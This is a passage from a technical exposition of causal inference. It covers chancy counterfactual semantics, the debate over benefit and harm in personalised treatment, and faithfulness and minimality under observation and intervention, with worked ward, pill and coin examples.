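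Galhotra and Halpern also get 0.42, and they split the assumption behind it into two parts. The first is that the outcomes of different variables' tables are independent, which they regard as equivalent to the ordinary independences of a Bayesian network. The second is that the outcomes of a single table are independent across different settings of the parents. The factorisation needs only the first part, because a variable's parents have just one setting in any actual case.

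In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) develops a new version of the semantics from independent potential outcomes and proves that it is equivalent to Galhotra and Halpern's. The new version agrees with the three-step rule on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, but not on every question. One example is the contradictory claim that an untreated patient who did not recover would, with the drug, both have recovered and not have recovered. The three-step rule evaluates the two halves separately and gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whereas the new version gives 0.

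Galhotra and Halpern warn that the second assumption can fail if a hidden variable affects the outcome under several settings. Suppose that half the trial's patients carry a mild strain and recover with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.6 if not, while the others recover with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The overall rates are still 0.7 and 0.4, but if we apply the rule within each strain and average, b is 0.38. If we swap the two strains' untreated rates, so that one strain has rates of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other 0.5 and 0.6, b is 0.46.

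Beckers therefore restricts the semantics to *causally complete* models, which include every cause that could improve the prediction of an outcome. This is stronger than causal sufficiency, which concerns only common causes. Watson and Beckers show that without causal completeness, b can again lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, even if every mechanism is chancy. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If the probability of recovery must stay between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the patient's hidden state, with or without the drug, b must lie between 0.36 and 0.52. Watson and Beckers caution that data can show only whether such limits are possible, not whether they are true.

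Beckers argues that a chancy table does not always mean that a cause is missing, even in a deterministic world. Suppose that the finest possible description of a system has three states, each with its own outcome, and that a model records only whether the system is in state 1. When it is not, the outcome can still vary. A further variable that settled the outcome would have to distinguish state 2 from state 3. But Beckers requires every combination of values to be possible, so the new variable would also have to divide state 1, which has no parts. One could instead model the three states themselves. Beckers accepts that a better choice of variables can help but thinks that nobody has a general criterion for choosing them.

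Even a complete model does not prove that potential outcomes are independent across settings. Beckers argues that in any actual case only one potential outcome describes something real, and the others are artefacts of the mathematics. Making them independent ensures that they carry no information. This is a reason not to read hidden connections into a complete model, but it means that 0.42 results from a convention about what counterfactuals mean and is not a finding about the patients. Epidemiologists had already worked with chancy counterfactuals, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) traces the idea back to papers by Sander Greenland and James Robins in the late 1980s.

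Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson are more cautious about *cross-world* independence, meaning independence between outcomes that no single intervention could produce together. Deterministic models with independent errors already assume some of it. If the ward's drug also affected discharge directly, independent errors would make a patient's recovery without the drug independent of whether the same patient would go home after taking the drug and recovering. Richardson and Robins prefer models that assume independence only within a single world, and these yield the same truncated factorisation. Deterministic models still leave open how one mechanism's outcomes under different settings are related. Beckers specifies this relation, as do Galhotra and Halpern.

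Completeness is easiest to defend for systems that people have built, and *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) applies the semantics to one such system, the language model. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token and samples one, so its mechanism is probabilistic by design. Every new token depends on the whole text so far, including the prompt. If the prompt had been different, every later token would have had different parents, so the rule keeps nothing from the actual output. To find out what the model might have written, one runs it again on the other prompt. Two other research groups instead hold the random numbers behind the sampling fixed, which favours outputs close to the actual one. Beckers grants that this is useful for some purposes, such as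 comparing models with fewer samples, but objects to treating it as the general meaning of the counterfactual. Computers generate these numbers deterministically, perhaps from the time of day, and few users who ask about another prompt mean to ask what the model would have written at one particular time.

### The dispute over individual treatment

The missing information matters in medicine if a drug might harm some of the people who take it. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that doctors should ideally treat only the patients whom the drug would help. Since nobody knows in advance who they are, the paper recommends that doctors consider the probability of benefit, b, and the probability of harm, h. In the trial, b − h is always 0.3, the average effect of the drug. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) defends the standard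 rule of treating whenever the average effect, given what the doctor knows about the patient, is positive.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, show that the standard rule is a special case of the other approach. One can write the general rule as: treat if and only if

b > (1 + λ) × h,

where λ measures aversion to harm and is zero under the standard rule. If λ is 2, the trial's drug is worth giving only if h is below 0.15. The trial allows any h from 0 to 0.3, so it does not settle the matter. With Beckers's semantics, h is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the rule recommends treatment.

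Dawid and Senn object that no amount of data can fully identify b and h, because an individual's response to the treatment not given is never observed. They also think fixed individual responses make sense only if the present state of the universe determines its entire future. Even then, doctors would have to rely on probabilities, since they lack the information needed to predict the outcome.

In reply to the first point, Mueller and Pearl argue that trials and ordinary medical records together can reveal more than either alone. In one of their examples, 10 per cent of the patients in a trial die, but patients who choose their own treatment all survive. The choice of treatment must therefore affect whether some patients survive, because otherwise those who chose for themselves would have died at the same rate.

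Such evidence usually narrows the range without reducing it to a single value. In Watson and Beckers's example, 49 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 21 per cent without it. If λ is 2, the rule recommends treatment only if h is below 0.14, but the trial allows values up to 0.21. Records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug lower this limit to 0.16, which is still too high. If we also assume that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, whatever their hidden state, the limit falls to 0.115 and the rule recommends treatment.

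Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches always agree about whether there is harm. As Watson and Beckers explain the result, the data imply that h is above zero exactly when the drug lowers the average recovery rate among the patients who would choose it or among those who would decline it, which an analyst can establish without counterfactuals. Even if the approaches agree about whether the data reveal harm, they can disagree about how much harm to accept, so a doctor with a high λ could still depart from the standard rule.

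Part of the dispute is about values. Dawid and Senn describe the counterfactual approach as "dangerously misguided". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) responds by deriving the approach from axioms for coherent choice. On the paper's view, statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to care about. The axioms show that caring about counterfactual harm is coherent, but they do not help a doctor find out how large h is.

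When mechanisms are probabilistic, it is less clear that h measures anything a doctor should avoid. If the model of the first trial is complete, the drug raises every patient's chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.7, yet h is 0.12. With λ = 3, a doctor following the rule would withhold the drug, because 0.42 is less than 4 × 0.12. Even a drug with no effect would have an h of 0.25 if patients recovered half the time with or without it. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that h includes such chance variation and suggest using a lower λ to allow for it. In the complete model, the case for the standard rule seems stronger still. Nothing could identify the 12 per cent in advance, and withholding the drug to protect them would lower their chance of recovery along with everyone else's.

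## Faithfulness and how it differs from the Markov condition

The Markov condition tells an investigator which independences to expect if a causal graph is right. To reason in the other direction, from an independence in the data to a missing causal connection, the investigator needs a further assumption. *Faithfulness* is the converse of the global Markov condition:

- Under the Markov condition, if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z.
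- Under faithfulness, if X and Y are independent given Z, then Z d-separates X from Y.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". Some writers call a distribution faithful only if it satisfies both conditions.

Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. Whatever the distribution, a complete graph satisfies the Markov condition because it implies no independences, and a graph with no arrows satisfies faithfulness because all its variables are d-separated. Adding arrows makes the Markov condition easier to satisfy and faithfulness harder. Requiring both narrows the possibilities to one class of Markov-equivalent graphs. Spirtes uses the chain A → B → C as an example. Any distribution that factorises along the chain also factorises along the graph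 with an extra arrow A → C, so the Markov condition alone is never grounds for preferring the chain. If A and C are independent given B, faithfulness rules out the extra arrow.

The two conditions also need different justifications. The Markov condition follows from deterministic mechanisms with independent errors, or from chancy mechanisms whose outcomes are independent given their causes. Faithfulness does not follow from these premises, because they do not limit the strength of each influence and so allow influences to cancel exactly. Papineau accepts this consequence in his theory of causation, on which causally linked quantities are generally correlated, except where the coefficients happen to balance. An intervention may also make the distribution unfaithful to the original graph, although it remains Markov to that graph, as Wildberger, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Interventional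 Kullback-Leibler Divergence*.

### Minimality

Causal minimality is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A graph is minimal for a distribution if the distribution factorises along it but would no longer do so if we removed any arrow. Equivalently, each variable depends on each of its parents, given its other parents. Faithfulness implies minimality because no set of other variables d-separates two variables joined by an arrow.

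Unlike faithfulness, minimality follows from modest assumptions about mechanisms. It holds if each parent changes the probabilities of its effect for at least one setting of the other parents, and every combination of the parents' values has positive probability. In the ward, the drug raises the probability of recovery in both mild and severe cases, so the arrow T → R is needed. But if doctors treated all the severe cases and no others, severity would determine treatment. Recovery would then be independent of treatment given severity, so minimality would fail even though the drug works.

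Pearl's version of minimality is stricter: it excludes a graph if another graph also fits the distribution and implies all the same independences and more. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) reports that methods which infer graphs from independences need at least Pearl's version, and that a condition between Pearl's version and faithfulness is enough.

### Influences that cancel

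Germund Hesslow gave the standard example of a faithfulness violation in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. The graph has the arrows pill → thrombosis, pill → pregnancy and pregnancy → thrombosis.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half the women who do not take the pill become pregnant, compared with a tenth of those who do. The risk of thrombosis is 1 in 1,000 for women who neither take the pill nor become pregnant. The pill adds 2 in 1,000 and pregnancy adds 5. The overall risks per 1,000 women are then

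without the pill: 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5,

with the pill: 1 + 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5.

The pill and thrombosis are independent, although the pill affects thrombosis along two paths. The true graph is minimal, because the pill still raises the risk among pregnant women and among the rest. But it is not faithful to the distribution, so an investigator who assumed faithfulness would reject it. Papineau points out that the data fit a different graph, pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, which is faithful but wrongly shows thrombosis as a cause of pregnancy.

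Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, work through the same graph with linear equations:

X1 = ε1,

X2 = a12 X1 + ε2,

X3 = a13 X1 + a23 X2 + ε3,

where the errors are independent and normal with variance 1. The covariance of X1 and X3 is a13 + a12 a23, the direct influence plus the product of the coefficients along the indirect path. It is zero if, for example, a12 = −0.5, a23 = 0.6 and a13 = 0.3.

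Cancellation can occur with only one causal path. X2 and X3 are independent if the correlation due to their common cause, X1, offsets the effect of X2 on X3. This nearly happens in the ward, where 58 per cent of treated patients and 60 per cent of untreated patients recover. If treated severe cases recovered with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5, both figures would be 60 per cent, and the drug would look useless. X1 and X2 can also be independent given X3. This happens when a12 = a13 a23, because the dependence created by conditioning on their common effect then offsets the direct influence of X1 on X2.

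### Two coins and a bell

In an example of Pearl's, a bell rings exactly when two fair coins show the same face. Each coin is a cause of the ringing but is uncorrelated with it, because whichever face one coin shows, the other is equally likely to match or differ.

Making the bell unreliable does not help. Suppose it errs 10 per cent of the time, so that it rings with probability 0.9 when the coins match and 0.1 when they differ. Whichever face the first coin shows, the probability of ringing is

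0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The connection would be detectable only if the coins were biased. For example, if the second coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the unreliable bell would ring with probability 0.58 when the first coin landed heads and 0.42 when it landed tails.

The example also shows that Pearl's version of minimality cannot replace faithfulness. Any two of the three variables are independent, and the joint distribution is symmetric in all three. A graph in which the bell and one coin cause the other coin therefore fits as well as the true graph. The true graph and both graphs of this kind are minimal in Pearl's sense, and one cannot tell from the independences alone which variable is the bell.

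### Deterministic links

Suppose that Y is an exact copy of X in the chain X → Y → Z. Then Y and Z are independent given X, because X determines Y. But X does not d-separate Y from Z, since an arrow joins them. The distribution also fits the fork Y ← X → Z, so we cannot tell from it whether Z responds to X or Y.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty is more general. Let X be the kinetic energies of all the particles in a gas, Y the temperature, which is a function of those energies, and Z the reading of an imperfect thermometer. X and Z are independent given Y, and Y and Z are independent given X. A faithful directed acyclic graph must represent both independencies as d-separations, which is possible only if Z is disconnected from X and Y. The Markov condition would then imply that Z is independent of X and Y, which is false because the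 thermometer responds to the temperature. No graph of these variables can therefore satisfy both conditions. The paper proposes replacing the graph with a set of independent background factors and treating every variable as a function of them. Its test for independence also works when some variables are functions of others.

This kind of violation disappears if the deterministic link is made probabilistic. Suppose Y copies X with probability 0.9, and Z copies Y with probability 0.8. Among cases with X = 1, Z is 1 with probability 0.8 when Y is 1 and 0.2 when Y is 0, so Y and Z are dependent given X. More generally, if every combination of values has positive probability, then a variable that is independent of Y given X, and of X given Y, is independent of the pair (X, Y), so the contradiction in the gas example cannot arise. Making only the thermometer probabilistic is not enough, because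 the exact link in that example is between the energies and the temperature and holds by definition.

Genuinely probabilistic mechanisms thus make faithfulness a somewhat safer assumption, but they do not rule out cancellation. In the pill example, pregnancy and thrombosis were already matters of chance, and the pill's effects on thrombosis still cancelled. Likewise, the unreliable bell was no more informative about either coin than the reliable one.

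### Why exact violations have measure zero

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines showed in 1993 that, for linear models with normal errors on a given graph, the parameter values that produce an unfaithful distribution have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning they occupy no volume in the space of all parameter values. Meek (2013) showed the same for discrete variables in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, first published in 1995.

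Each additional independence holds only if some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. For the pill, the polynomial is a13 + a12 a23. For the unreliable bell, if q is the probability that the second coin lands heads, the rates of ringing after heads and after tails on the first coin differ by 0.8 × (2q − 1), which is zero only at q = 0.5. The proof has to show that none of these polynomials is zero for all parameter values. (Meek's original argument for this step relied on a property that two-valued variables do not always have, and Meek corrected it in 1998.) The zeros of such a polynomial form a surface with no volume, and a finite graph has only finitely many of these surfaces.

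To conclude that unfaithful distributions have probability zero, we must assume that the parameters come from a smooth distribution, which gives no single value a positive probability. Under this assumption, a table entry of exactly 0, 1 or 1/2 also has probability zero, so the theorem does not cover deterministic mechanisms or exactly fair coins.

The theorem also takes the graph as given. Without a fixed graph, the same reasoning would count against missing arrows. The ward's joint distribution has nine free parameters, whereas an unrestricted distribution over four binary variables has fifteen, so the distributions that fit the ward's graph have measure zero among all distributions. An investigator who infers a missing arrow from an exact independence must therefore already think that a missing arrow is a serious possibility and that an exact balance is not. This assumption is often reasonable,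 since many things have no influence on each other, but it does not follow from the theorem.

Boeken and colleagues extend the defence to distributions of any form. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. By this measure, the faithful distributions for a given graph are *open* and *dense* among those that satisfy the Markov condition. Open means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and dense means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it.

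Boeken and colleagues prove density by mixing an unfaithful model with a faithful one, which gets a small weight. They mix each mechanism separately, because a single random switch between two complete models would act as a hidden common cause. Each missing dependence then appears whenever the weight is positive and small enough. They prove similar results for some restricted classes of models and for models with unobserved variables.

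These results make exact unfaithfulness atypical in a second sense, but neither sense determines how often it occurs. Boeken and colleagues point out that a set can be atypical in one sense but not the other, since some subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 have an open and dense complement but still have measure 1/2. Also, "a small enough change" may be very small.

### Near-violations

With finite data, a very weak dependence looks like independence. In the ward, a researcher would need records of about 19,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the dependence between treatment and recovery at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Meek concluded that the interesting problems in learning graphs from data concern such near-violations of faithfulness, not exact ones.

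Spirtes and colleagues designed the PC algorithm to infer a graph from tests of conditional independence. Uhler and colleagues report a 2003 result by Robins and others about methods of this kind. For each faithful distribution, the PC algorithm finds the right class of graphs if it has enough data. But no single amount of data is enough for all faithful distributions, because some are arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones.

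Zhang and Spirtes therefore introduced a stronger assumption in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). A normal distribution is λ-strong-faithful if, whenever a set of variables does not d-separate two others, the absolute value of their correlation given that set exceeds λ. They showed that for any positive λ, one sample size works for every distribution that meets the assumption. The λ needed shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so a hundred times as much data allows a λ about one tenth as large.

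The set of parameters that violate strong faithfulness has positive volume, whereas the set that violates faithfulness exactly has zero volume. Strong faithfulness also rules out a region around each surface of unfaithful parameters, with a thickness that depends on λ, and large graphs have many such surfaces. With ten variables, there are 45 pairs and 256 possible conditioning sets for each pair, so there can be thousands of partial correlations, and a single one below λ in absolute value is enough for a violation.

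Uhler and colleagues simulated graphs of ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, drawing the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly 100 per cent of them violated strong faithfulness for λ = 0.1, about 90 per cent for λ = 0.01 and about 70 per cent for λ = 0.001.

They also proved lower bounds for particular shapes of graph. For ten variables, their formulas give these minimum shares of parameter space:

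| Shape of the graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Single ring of variables, with no directed cycle | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Eight parallel paths from one variable to another | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.64 |

In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so influences cannot cancel, and near-violations of faithfulness come from weak arrows. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients from their simulations, trees violated strong faithfulness much less often. Graphs with many parallel paths hardly improved, because strong influences can cancel as easily as weak ones. A method that relies on faithfulness can therefore miss large effects, which is more serious than missing negligible ones.

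The percentages depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients. Coefficients clustered near zero would make violations more common, and coefficients near −1 or 1 would make them rarer. A violation may also affect only one arrow in the inferred graph. Still, the simulations undermine the inference that, because exact violations have measure zero, violations are not a practical concern. Papineau likewise calls exact cancellation "an unlucky freak" but approximate cancellation a real danger for researchers.

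Knowing the order of the variables avoids much of the trouble. If X1 comes before X2 and X2 before X3, an investigator can test each of the three possible arrows by checking whether its coefficient is zero given the earlier variables. The investigator then needs minimality but not faithfulness.

### Systems that cancel by design

A smooth distribution of parameters poorly describes systems that someone has built, or that evolution has shaped, to keep a quantity constant. Boeken and colleagues mention a thermostat. When an open window lets in cold air, the thermostat turns up the heating and the room temperature stays the same. The influences cancel because of how the system works, not by coincidence. Kennaway argues that such control systems are common in living things and machines, citing body temperature and cruise control, and that changing their parameters does not restore faithfulness.

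Kennaway's simplest model has a disturbance D, such as the weather, a controlled quantity P and the controller's output O. The controller tries to keep P at zero:

P = O + D,

rate of change of O = −kP,

where k is a positive constant. D affects P directly, and P and O affect each other, but D affects O only through P. In a simulation with k = 100, the correlation between D and O was −0.999. The correlation between P and O was 0.002, and that between P and D was 0.043. Kennaway treats both of these as indistinguishable from zero, because a simulation of this length can produce correlations of up to about 0.05 by chance. The strong correlation is therefore between the two variables with no direct connection.

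The two small correlations have different explanations. O changes at a rate proportional to P, and a bounded quantity is uncorrelated in the long run with its own rate of change, so O and P are uncorrelated in the long run whatever the value of k. But this applies only to values at the same moment. In a graph with separate variables for each moment, O an instant later depends on the current P, even given the current O, so sufficiently frequent measurements would reveal the connection.

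The correlation between P and D is not exactly zero. Since P = O + D, and P and O are uncorrelated, the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, which was 1/23.2, or 0.043, in the simulation. This ratio measures how much of the disturbance the controller lets through. A larger k makes it smaller but never zero, so this controller only nearly violates faithfulness, and enough data could detect the remaining correlation.

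Kennaway concludes that no method which requires faithfulness applies to control systems. This seems right for data that record each variable at a single moment. Control systems contain feedback, so acyclic graphs can represent them only if the same variable at different times is treated as different variables. Even then, the correlations that would reveal the causal relations stay small when control is good. The measure-zero theorems do not answer this objection, because design and natural selection favour the parameters that are improbable under the theorems' assumptions. Physicists who accept fine-tuned models of entangled particles need a similar explanation of why the balance should hold. Before relying on faithfulness, an investigator therefore needs some reason to think that nothing in the system regulates the quantities under study.

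### Parents that make no probabilistic difference

Beckers's models allow arrows that violate even minimality. Beckers treats the graph as a separate part of the model and does not require a mechanism to give different results for different values of a parent. One variable can therefore be a parent of another without affecting the other's probabilities.

Suppose someone chooses which of two fair coins to toss, and the result of each toss is irreducibly chancy. Let X be the choice of coin and Y the result. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both values of X, so the joint distribution factorises equally well with or without an arrow from X to Y. Minimality and faithfulness would both exclude the arrow.

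The arrow still affects counterfactuals. Under Beckers's rule, a variable gets a fresh draw only if one of its parents changes. Suppose the first coin was tossed and landed heads. With the arrow, the probability of heads if the second coin had been tossed instead is 0.5. Without the arrow, it is 1, as if the first coin's result carried over to the second. The answer of 0.5 is more sensible, because tossing the second coin would have been a different chance event.

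A table with identical rows can also arise when a model leaves out a cause. If we include the bell and the first coin but not the second, the bell's table has 0.5 in every row, whether the first coin lands heads or tails. Adding the second coin would reveal the first coin's influence. In the choice between two chancy coins, there is no such variable to add, so we can justify the arrow only by knowing how the toss works.

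## Faithfulness under interventions

After a hard intervention, the new distribution still factorises along the graph without the arrows into the target, so the Markov condition carries over from observation to experiment. Faithfulness may not carry over, because an intervention can make a faithful distribution unfaithful or an unfaithful one faithful.

### Two variants of the ward

Both variants leave out discharge and keep severity S, treatment T and recovery R. In the first, untreated mild cases recover with probability 0.675 instead of 0.7, and the other table entries stay the same. The ward's records then show the same recovery rate with and without the drug:

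P(R = 1 | T = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58,

P(R = 1 | T = 0) = 0.8 × 0.675 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58.

Treatment and recovery are independent despite the arrow between them, so the distribution is unfaithful. But if the hospital treated everyone, 70 per cent would recover, and if it treated no one, 43.75 per cent would (0.5 × 0.675 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4375). A randomised trial would therefore detect the effect, and the distribution in the trial is faithful to the graph T → R ← S.

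In the second variant, the drug helps mild cases and harms severe ones. Half of the untreated patients recover, whatever their severity. With the drug, the probability is 0.7 in mild cases and 0.3 in severe ones. The records now contain no independences at all, so they are faithful to the ward's graph. In particular, recovery is less common among treated patients:

P(R = 1 | T = 1) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38,

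P(R = 1 | T = 0) = 0.50.

In a randomised trial, the probability of recovery would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 with the drug and 0.50 without it. Treatment and recovery would therefore be independent in the trial, although the intervention does not remove the arrow T → R.

Whether the drug's effects balance depends on the mix of mild and severe cases in each group. In the records, the doctors' choices determine that mix, whereas in a trial both groups have the same mix as the whole ward. An intervention on treatment can therefore destroy a balance or create one. A trial that also recorded severity would show the drug's effect in both variants. If a cause has no parents, randomising it leaves the mix as it was. In Hesslow's example, a trial of the contraceptive pill would show the same 3.5 cases of thrombosis per 1,000 women in both arms.

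A balance that appears only after an intervention is still an exact coincidence. Eberhardt points out in *Direct Cause* that Meek's measure-zero argument extends to such cases, where it has the same weaknesses as it does for observational data.

### Constants and comparisons

If the hospital treats everyone, T equals 1 for every patient. A constant is independent of everything, so recovery is independent of treatment in this ward however powerful the drug is. This independence is therefore no evidence against the drug. The graph still contains T → R, so the distribution is unfaithful, as it always is when a cause is fixed at a constant. The recovery rate of 0.70 in the first variant is informative only when compared with a rate from another regime, such as the 0.4375 with no one treated. A randomised trial includes such a comparison because both values of T occur in it.

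Comparing the trial's arms with the undisturbed ward can reveal an influence that comparing them only with each other misses. In the second variant, the recovery rate is 0.50 whether the hospital treats everyone or no one. In the undisturbed ward it is only 0.44, because the doctors give the drug mainly to severe cases, whom it harms. Either policy would end this pattern and so raise the recovery rate.

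The reverse can happen in the first variant. If a trial treated about 54 per cent of patients, the overall recovery rate would stay at 0.58, although the rates in the two arms would differ by 26 percentage points. Comparisons with earlier records are also risky in practice because something else on the ward may have changed since, whereas the arms of a trial run at the same time.

### Definitions of interventional faithfulness

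Versions of faithfulness for experimental data differ in the comparisons they make. The most direct extension applies ordinary faithfulness to each experiment separately. It requires that, after every intervention, the only independences are those that d-separation implies for the graph without the arrows into the target. Eberhardt considers this extension natural, but the second variant violates this requirement.

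A further requirement is the converse of the interventional Markov property. If the distribution of a set of variables A given another set B is the same in two regimes, B must d-separate A from the regime node. Mascaro and Castelletti require this as well as faithfulness in every experiment. They also require every combination of values to have positive density, which excludes interventions that set a variable to a constant. Brouillard and colleagues require ordinary faithfulness only for the observational distribution.

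The second variant separates these two definitions. Imagine a trial that treats 60 per cent of its patients at random. The overall recovery rate rises from 0.44 to 0.50, and the rate among treated patients rises from 0.38 to 0.50. Every distribution that the graph allows to change does change, so Brouillard and colleagues' assumption holds. Mascaro and Castelletti's assumption fails because treatment and recovery are independent within the trial. (With a fair coin, both would fail for a trivial reason: half of the patients already get the drug, so its overall frequency would not change.)

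Soft interventions can also go unnoticed. In an example from Brouillard and colleagues, a cause equals 1 half the time, and its effect equals 1 with probability 3/4 if the cause does and 1/4 otherwise. An intervention on the effect that swaps these two probabilities changes the mechanism, but the effect still equals 1 half the time.

Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, compare only the distributions of single variables. They assume that intervening on X changes the distribution of Y by more than a threshold ε if and only if a directed path leads from X to Y. They were prompted by benchmarks on gene networks, in which simple comparisons of this kind had outperformed established methods for inferring graphs. If the data include an intervention on every variable, the assumption is enough to recover a correct causal order, though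 not the graph itself.

Chevalley and colleagues state that the assumption holds with ε = 0 whenever each intervention gives every value some probability and each directed path produces a total effect. But the new distribution of the cause must also differ from the old one in a way that affects its descendants. In the first variant, the trial that treats 54 per cent of patients meets both of their conditions, yet the distribution of recovery does not change.

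The pill violates the assumption because thrombosis is its descendant but does not respond to interventions on it. Chevalley and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, under which only a variable's children are sure to respond. This allows a cause's influence to cancel out on a remote descendant, but not on a child. Thrombosis is a child of the pill, so the example violates the weaker assumption too.

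An even narrower assumption concerns only means. Zhang, Squires and Uhler (2021), in *Matching a Desired Causal State via Shift Interventions*, look for a set of shifts that brings the mean of every variable to a chosen target. They assume that if a variable's mean is already on target, neither that variable nor any variable upstream of it needs a shift. This can fail when shifts offset each other. For instance, if X3 = X1 + 2X2, then raising X1 by 1, lowering X2 by 1 and adding 1 directly to X3 leaves the mean of X3 unchanged.

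### Holding everything else fixed

Woodward's test for a *direct* cause uses further interventions to hold all the other variables in the chosen set fixed, so it can find influences that a trial of the cause alone would miss. For example, if doctors prevented all pregnancies by other means, the risk of thrombosis would be 1 in 1,000 without the pill and 3 in 1,000 with it.

Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, use the interventionist account to defend minimality, the requirement that no arrow be superfluous. On that account, a direct cause changes the probabilities of its effect for some setting of the effect's other parents. They show that minimality follows from the account and the Markov condition if every combination of values has positive probability.

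The argument can fail when mechanisms are deterministic, as when the ward's doctors treat all severe cases and no mild ones. Zhang and Spirtes argue that the interventionist account supports minimality even then, though only on pragmatic grounds. They recommend judging an assumption about causal structure partly by how people will use the resulting graph to reason about counterfactuals.

In *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, Gebharter and Schurz prove a converse. Given the Markov condition, minimality and suitable interventions, the graph has an arrow from X to Y exactly when X passes Woodward's test. They stress that an experimenter can conclude that X does not directly cause Y only if they can set the other variables to every possible value. In the second variant, for example, if an experimenter could only withhold the drug, severity would seem to have no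 direct influence on recovery, since half of the untreated patients recover in both severity groups.

These results support only a condition much weaker than faithfulness. Both variants of the ward and the pill example satisfy minimality. But Woodward's test suggests that an experimenter might manage without faithfulness by eliminating the other paths before testing whether an arrow exists.

### Requiring a response only along a single path

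Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, turn this idea into a method for finding the whole graph. In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, and B compensates for changes in A, so suppressing A has no visible effect on C. They argue that such compensation is common in living things, so a method should not assume that it doesn't happen.

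Their method relies on two assumptions about *change sets*. The change set of an intervention contains every variable whose own distribution the intervention changes.

*Intervention locality*, the counterpart of the Markov condition, is the assumption that the change set can include only the targets and their descendants. Mazaheri and colleagues derive this from structural causal models, but the truncated factorisation is enough, so the mechanisms can be probabilistic. If a variable is neither a target nor a descendant of one, none of its ancestors is a target, and all the factors that determine its distribution stay the same.

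Locality is also weaker than the Markov condition, because it doesn't constrain how variables are correlated within one regime. Cartwright's factory satisfies locality, because removing either product leaves the frequency of the other unchanged. A method that relies on change sets would correctly draw C ← A → W, but one that relies on conditional independence would wrongly connect the two products, because they are correlated even when the factory is running. Factorising along the correct graph still gives the wrong joint probability for the two products.

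The other assumption, *intervention-immediacy faithfulness*, replaces the usual converse. B is a *most immediate child* of A if the arrow A → B is the only directed path from A to B. In that case, B must respond to an intervention on A. The same must hold in the graph that remains after the experimenter intervenes on other variables and so removes them. If two or more directed paths from A to B remain, the assumption does not require B to respond.

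Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child. The child that comes earliest in a causal order qualifies, because any other path from the parent to it would have to begin with an even earlier child. The pill's most immediate child is pregnancy, and thrombosis becomes one only when someone holds pregnancy fixed.

The following table applies the definitions to four examples. The last is Pearl's bell, which rings exactly when two fair coins match. The trials randomise treatment (for 60 per cent of patients), the pill or one coin. The interventions for the last two rows treat everyone, make every case severe, give every woman the pill, prevent all pregnancies, or set a coin to heads.

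| Requirement | First variant | Second variant | Pill | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimality | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Faithfulness without intervention | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Faithfulness within the trial | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Brouillard and colleagues' assumption | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Mascaro and Castelletti's assumption | fails | fails | fails | fails |
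| Every descendant responds | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Every most immediate child responds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The newest assumption still excludes cases like the bell, which rings half the time even when one coin is set to heads. Each coin affects the bell through a single arrow, and its influence averages out across cases rather than being cancelled by a second path. The assumption holds in the second variant only because the doctors' choices depend on severity. If they had already been treating patients at random, a switch to treating everyone would leave recovery at 0.50, and the assumption would fail.

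### How a second intervention exposes a cancelled path

In the pill example, suppose half of all women take the pill. Then 30 per cent become pregnant, and the overall risk of thrombosis is 3.5 per 1,000.

1. Intervene on each variable alone and draw an arrow to every other variable that changes. Giving all women the pill lowers the pregnancy rate to 10 per cent but leaves the risk of thrombosis at 3.5. Preventing all pregnancies lowers that risk to 2. Intervening on thrombosis changes nothing else. This gives pill → pregnancy → thrombosis.
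2. Add an arrow from each variable to everything it can reach along the arrows found so far. This adds pill → thrombosis.
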